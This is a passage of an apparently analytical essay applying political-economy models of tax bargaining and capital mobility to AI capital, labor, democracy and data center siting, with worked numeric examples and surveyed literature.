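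Silve and Verdier find an exception when the elite is fairly large. Its members choose the tax together, but each decides alone whether to send wealth abroad. A large elite needs its own members' taxes, so it may have to keep the rate low enough that they leave their wealth at home. If the elite in the example were 60 percent of families, letting its members freely move wealth abroad would cut the tax from 49 percent to 20 percent. Elite families would be slightly poorer, and outsiders could join the elite more easily.

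In Silve and Verdier's model, which is not based on data, elites who can hold wealth abroad usually keep power for longer. Freeman and Quinn, by contrast, thought such elites had less reason to resist democracy. Both are plausible, because a family with its money in another country has less to lose if the poor win the vote, but also less to lose from bad government at home. Freeman and Quinn's results suggest that the first effect was stronger in the countries they studied. But a country can be open to international finance even if most of its people cannot use it, so their test does not separate countries where everyone can move wealth abroad from those where only the elite can.

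## Applying the argument to AI capital and human labor

If AI comes to do most of the work that people now do for wages, workers, who pay tax on wages and can seldom leave the country, take the place of landowners in the argument. The owners of AI capital (the models, chips and data centers that do the work) take the place of merchants. A government short of money has to decide which group to please.

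Bates and Lien wrote nothing about AI, and the writers who apply similar reasoning to it mostly draw on other work. Boix's *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) builds on his 2003 book, and von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) builds partly on Boix. Neither cites the 1985 article. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states will need their citizens less, and draw on Charles Tilly and Margaret Levi for the history of states' dependence on their people.

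### Two forecasts about mobile capital

Boix expects AI to make assets less tied to place. He writes that digital know-how seems usable everywhere and hard to control across borders. He expects asset specificity to fall if AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, and to fall steeply if it replaces all labor. By the logic of his 2003 book, lower asset specificity favors democracy, while growing inequality works against it.

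He thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich countries. Of the 69 democratic breakdowns he counts between 1800 and 2007, none happened in a country with an income per head above $10,000. He also expects elections to push politicians to repair the damage, a process he calls "re-equilibration". But this record comes from economies that needed most people's labor, and AI might change that.

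Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries. Companies whose factories need no workers have no reason to seek out cheap labor, so they may move production back to the rich countries where their customers live. A poorer country's government could offer the owners every policy concession they wanted and still lose the factory.

Von Knebel accepts much the same theory about mobile capital as Boix but, unlike Boix, doubts that AI capital will be mobile. If data and computing power resemble oil, he writes, economic growth could coexist with stable dictatorship, as it does in the Gulf states. He also expects automation to strip workers of bargaining power, since elites who no longer need people to staff factories or fight wars would gain little by sharing power.

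Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, offer a way to see how much the answer matters. In their model of a democracy, workers are the majority and set the highest tax the government can collect. Capital owners can put up with it, or overthrow the government and repress the workers. Repression costs a share R of national output and fails with probability χ. Once the capital stock is very large, owners prefer a coup if the highest collectable tax rate is above

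1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

In Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, if repression would cost 20 percent of output and fail one time in ten, the threshold tax rate is 28 percent. (The percentages in this example are invented.) They note that the limit on taxes may exist because owners can hide capital or invest it abroad. If that kept the tax to 25 percent, the owners would leave democracy alone. But they also suggest that AI could make repression cheaper. If it cost only 5 percent of output, the threshold would fall to 14.5 percent, and the same 25 percent tax would put democracy in danger. In this model, mobile capital protects democracy only while repression stays expensive.

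### Governments that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues note that states have needed people mainly for taxes, work and military service. Even autocrats therefore had some reason to educate their subjects and keep them cooperative. If AI produces most of the output, it will also generate much of the tax revenue, and rulers will have less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded this way to a rentier state, one that lives on income such as oil revenue. They add that AI could take over much of the work of police and soldiers, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order.

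Sharing out the money would not solve this problem, in their view, because citizens who live on government payments depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes similarly argues in *The AI curse* that AI can weaken democracy just by making elites less dependent on ordinary people, even if it doesn't make those people useless. People on a stipend could still buy things, but they would have much less to withhold.

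Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Figures that high probably count all personal income tax, including tax on dividends and other investment income, so the share from wages alone is likely to be lower.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood warn that this tax base may shrink just when redistribution is most needed. In a later paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that consumption taxes could replace much of the lost revenue at first. But if autonomous AI systems come to absorb a growing share of resources, taxing what humans consume may not raise enough either. Consumption taxes would also add little to citizens' leverage if most people lived on a public stipend, because the government would be collecting back money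 it had paid out.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI directly through a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A drawback suggested by the 1985 model is that a government dependent on this tax would have good reason to keep AI companies happy. Dorrell raises the same worry about governments that fund a basic income from the profits of large technology companies.

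Some critics reject the premise that AI will erode the tax base. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that this would happen only if labor's share of income fell dramatically and stayed down for years. ITIF considers that highly unlikely because displaced workers tend to find other work. Estimates cited by Boix offer some support, showing that labor's share of US national income fell from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent from the mid-1980s onward, a real but limited decline. But ITIF's argument holds only if AI can't also do displaced workers' new jobs more cheaply.

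Tom Davidson gives a better reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that human labor may lose its value, but argues that people would still own the capital and receive the income from it. Even if AI systems earned substantial wages, he thinks governments could easily tax them at more than 50 percent and distribute the proceeds. This is a strong objection to the idea that humanity as a whole would lose control of the economy. But Davidson concedes that states may stop putting their citizens first, and that power may concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. Bates and Lien's question was which people a government listens to, and on that question Davidson and Kulveit's group largely agree.

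### What workers could still withhold

A worker might lack influence because she can't leave or because she has little income left to tax. We can separate these causes with the formula from the earlier two-group example. Policy again runs from 0 to 1. Workers want 0, AI owners want 1, and the government charges everyone the same tax. How readily each group withdraws from the tax base is measured by e, which is 0.5 for workers throughout.

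| | Workers' tax base | AI owners' tax base | AI owners' e | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| After automation, mobile AI capital | 20 | 80 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| After automation, AI capital that can barely move | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Neither group's mobility changes between the first row and the second. Workers lose influence because the government loses less revenue when it sets policy they dislike. Economic growth would not restore that influence. If the economy quadrupled, so that workers still had 80 units and AI owners had 320, policy would again settle at 0.92. Separate tax rates for the two groups would not restore it either, since policy would still move from about 0.16 before automation to about 0.81 after it.

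In the third row, AI owners are less mobile than workers but still get more of what they want because they pay so much of the tax.

If AI capital could not move at all, the formula would put policy at 0, exactly where the workers want it, but the government would lose little revenue by choosing a different policy. Moving policy all the way to 1 would shrink the workers' tax base by only 2.5 units, compared with 10 before automation. A government with policy goals of its own would probably accept that loss, as a ruler with oil wells can.

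Citizens can therefore lose influence whether or not AI capital is mobile. Owners of mobile AI capital could dictate terms to the government, while a government with captive AI capital could stop having to please anyone. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe similar dangers in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*: a state with overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, and a state that loses its legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI. They study what governments are able to do and don't model tax bargaining.

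Workers can also strike, a form of leverage that the tax model leaves out. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that kept studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. American dockworkers later demanded a total ban on automating gates, cranes and lorries, but settled for protection against fully automated equipment. They had leverage because the ports needed them, even though they couldn't move the docks elsewhere. Such strikes work only while employers still need the strikers, so workers who want a say over automation have a reason to bargain early.

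After that, people who can't leave may still organize, like the townspeople facing a higher price for water. But they would have to threaten a government with something like disorder or defeat at the polls, rather than lost work or lost taxes.

### Models can move, but data centers stay put

Whether AI capital is mobile depends on which part a government tries to tax. A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that its owner can copy to a computer in another country. The engineers who know how to build the next model can emigrate. A company can also arrange for a subsidiary in a low-tax country to own the rights to the model and collect the profits. These assets resemble the merchant's coin and credit in being easy to move. But a model earns nothing without chips and electricity, so its owner can move it only to places that have plenty of both. This favors the largest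 countries, which Hirschman expected to suffer least from capital flight.

The US already taxes labor more heavily than equipment and software. Dorrell cites an estimate by Acemoglu that taxes add about 25 percent to what an employer pays for labor, but only about 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment. At those rates, the government collects $12,500 on $50,000 of wages and $2,500 on $50,000 of software. The 1985 model would predict lower taxes on mobile assets, although governments also tax equipment lightly to encourage investment.

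Closing the gap could be expensive. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund, whose work Dorrell also describes, modeled a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain. In the model, the tax limited inequality, but households lost more than twice as much income in total as the government collected.

Governments have tried to make exit less rewarding by acting together. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies, so that moving profits to a tax haven would save them less. President Trump withdrew US support in January 2025. A year later, the countries in the scheme agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main cross-border rules, though other countries can still apply the minimum to profits those groups report within their borders. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so the exemption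 weakens the scheme where AI profits are likely to be greatest.

Before a data center is built, its owner can choose among many sites and make governments compete for the project. Afterward, the building and its grid connection stay where they are, so the government can impose worse terms, a problem known as the obsolescing bargain. Owners therefore ask for favorable terms before they build. Many US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and Virginia's legislative auditors put the value of that state's exemption at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

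Once the data center is running, the county could in principle raise its property tax, but it would have to be careful, because chips go out of date within a few years and the owner can install the next ones elsewhere. This weakens the comparison with oil, which troubles von Knebel. An oil company has to drill where the oil is, but a data center can be built anywhere with enough power and a government willing to allow it.

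### Voters and the power to refuse

Data centers usually need permission from local governments, whose voters tend to oppose them. In a Gallup survey from March 2026 that Holmes cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed it. Holmes attributes the opposition to higher power bills, threatened water supplies and the small number of permanent local jobs. He considers local permission one of the last kinds of leverage citizens have over the owners of AI.

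Residents who oppose a data center have leverage over permission because they already have a vote that counts, whatever they pay in tax. In the bargaining that Bates and Lien describe, leverage comes from the threat to take taxable wealth away. These residents make no such threat, and they may be turning down a large new taxpayer. A council interested only in revenue would often grant permission. If councils refuse it because of these voters, that would support Boix's hope that elections can make governments respond to the harm AI does, at least on a matter that people notice in their electricity bills.

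The opposition also fits a prediction by Jacobs and Zamparelli in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*. In their model, households that live mainly on wages want less automation than those that rely on capital. Where wealth is more concentrated than labor, a system of one person, one vote produces less automation than would maximize output, while one dollar, one vote may produce too much. American politics has elements of both, and capital owners who can buy influence through campaign contributions don't need to threaten to leave. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of households gave between 10 and 15 percent of all contributions to US federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

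One town's refusal may also do no more than relocate a project, because an owner who has not yet built can take it to the next county. Refusals would hurt the industry far more if many places refused. Holmes points out that a government committed to the industry could then overrule them by seizing land through eminent domain, overriding local planning rules with federal law or using emergency powers over the electricity grid.
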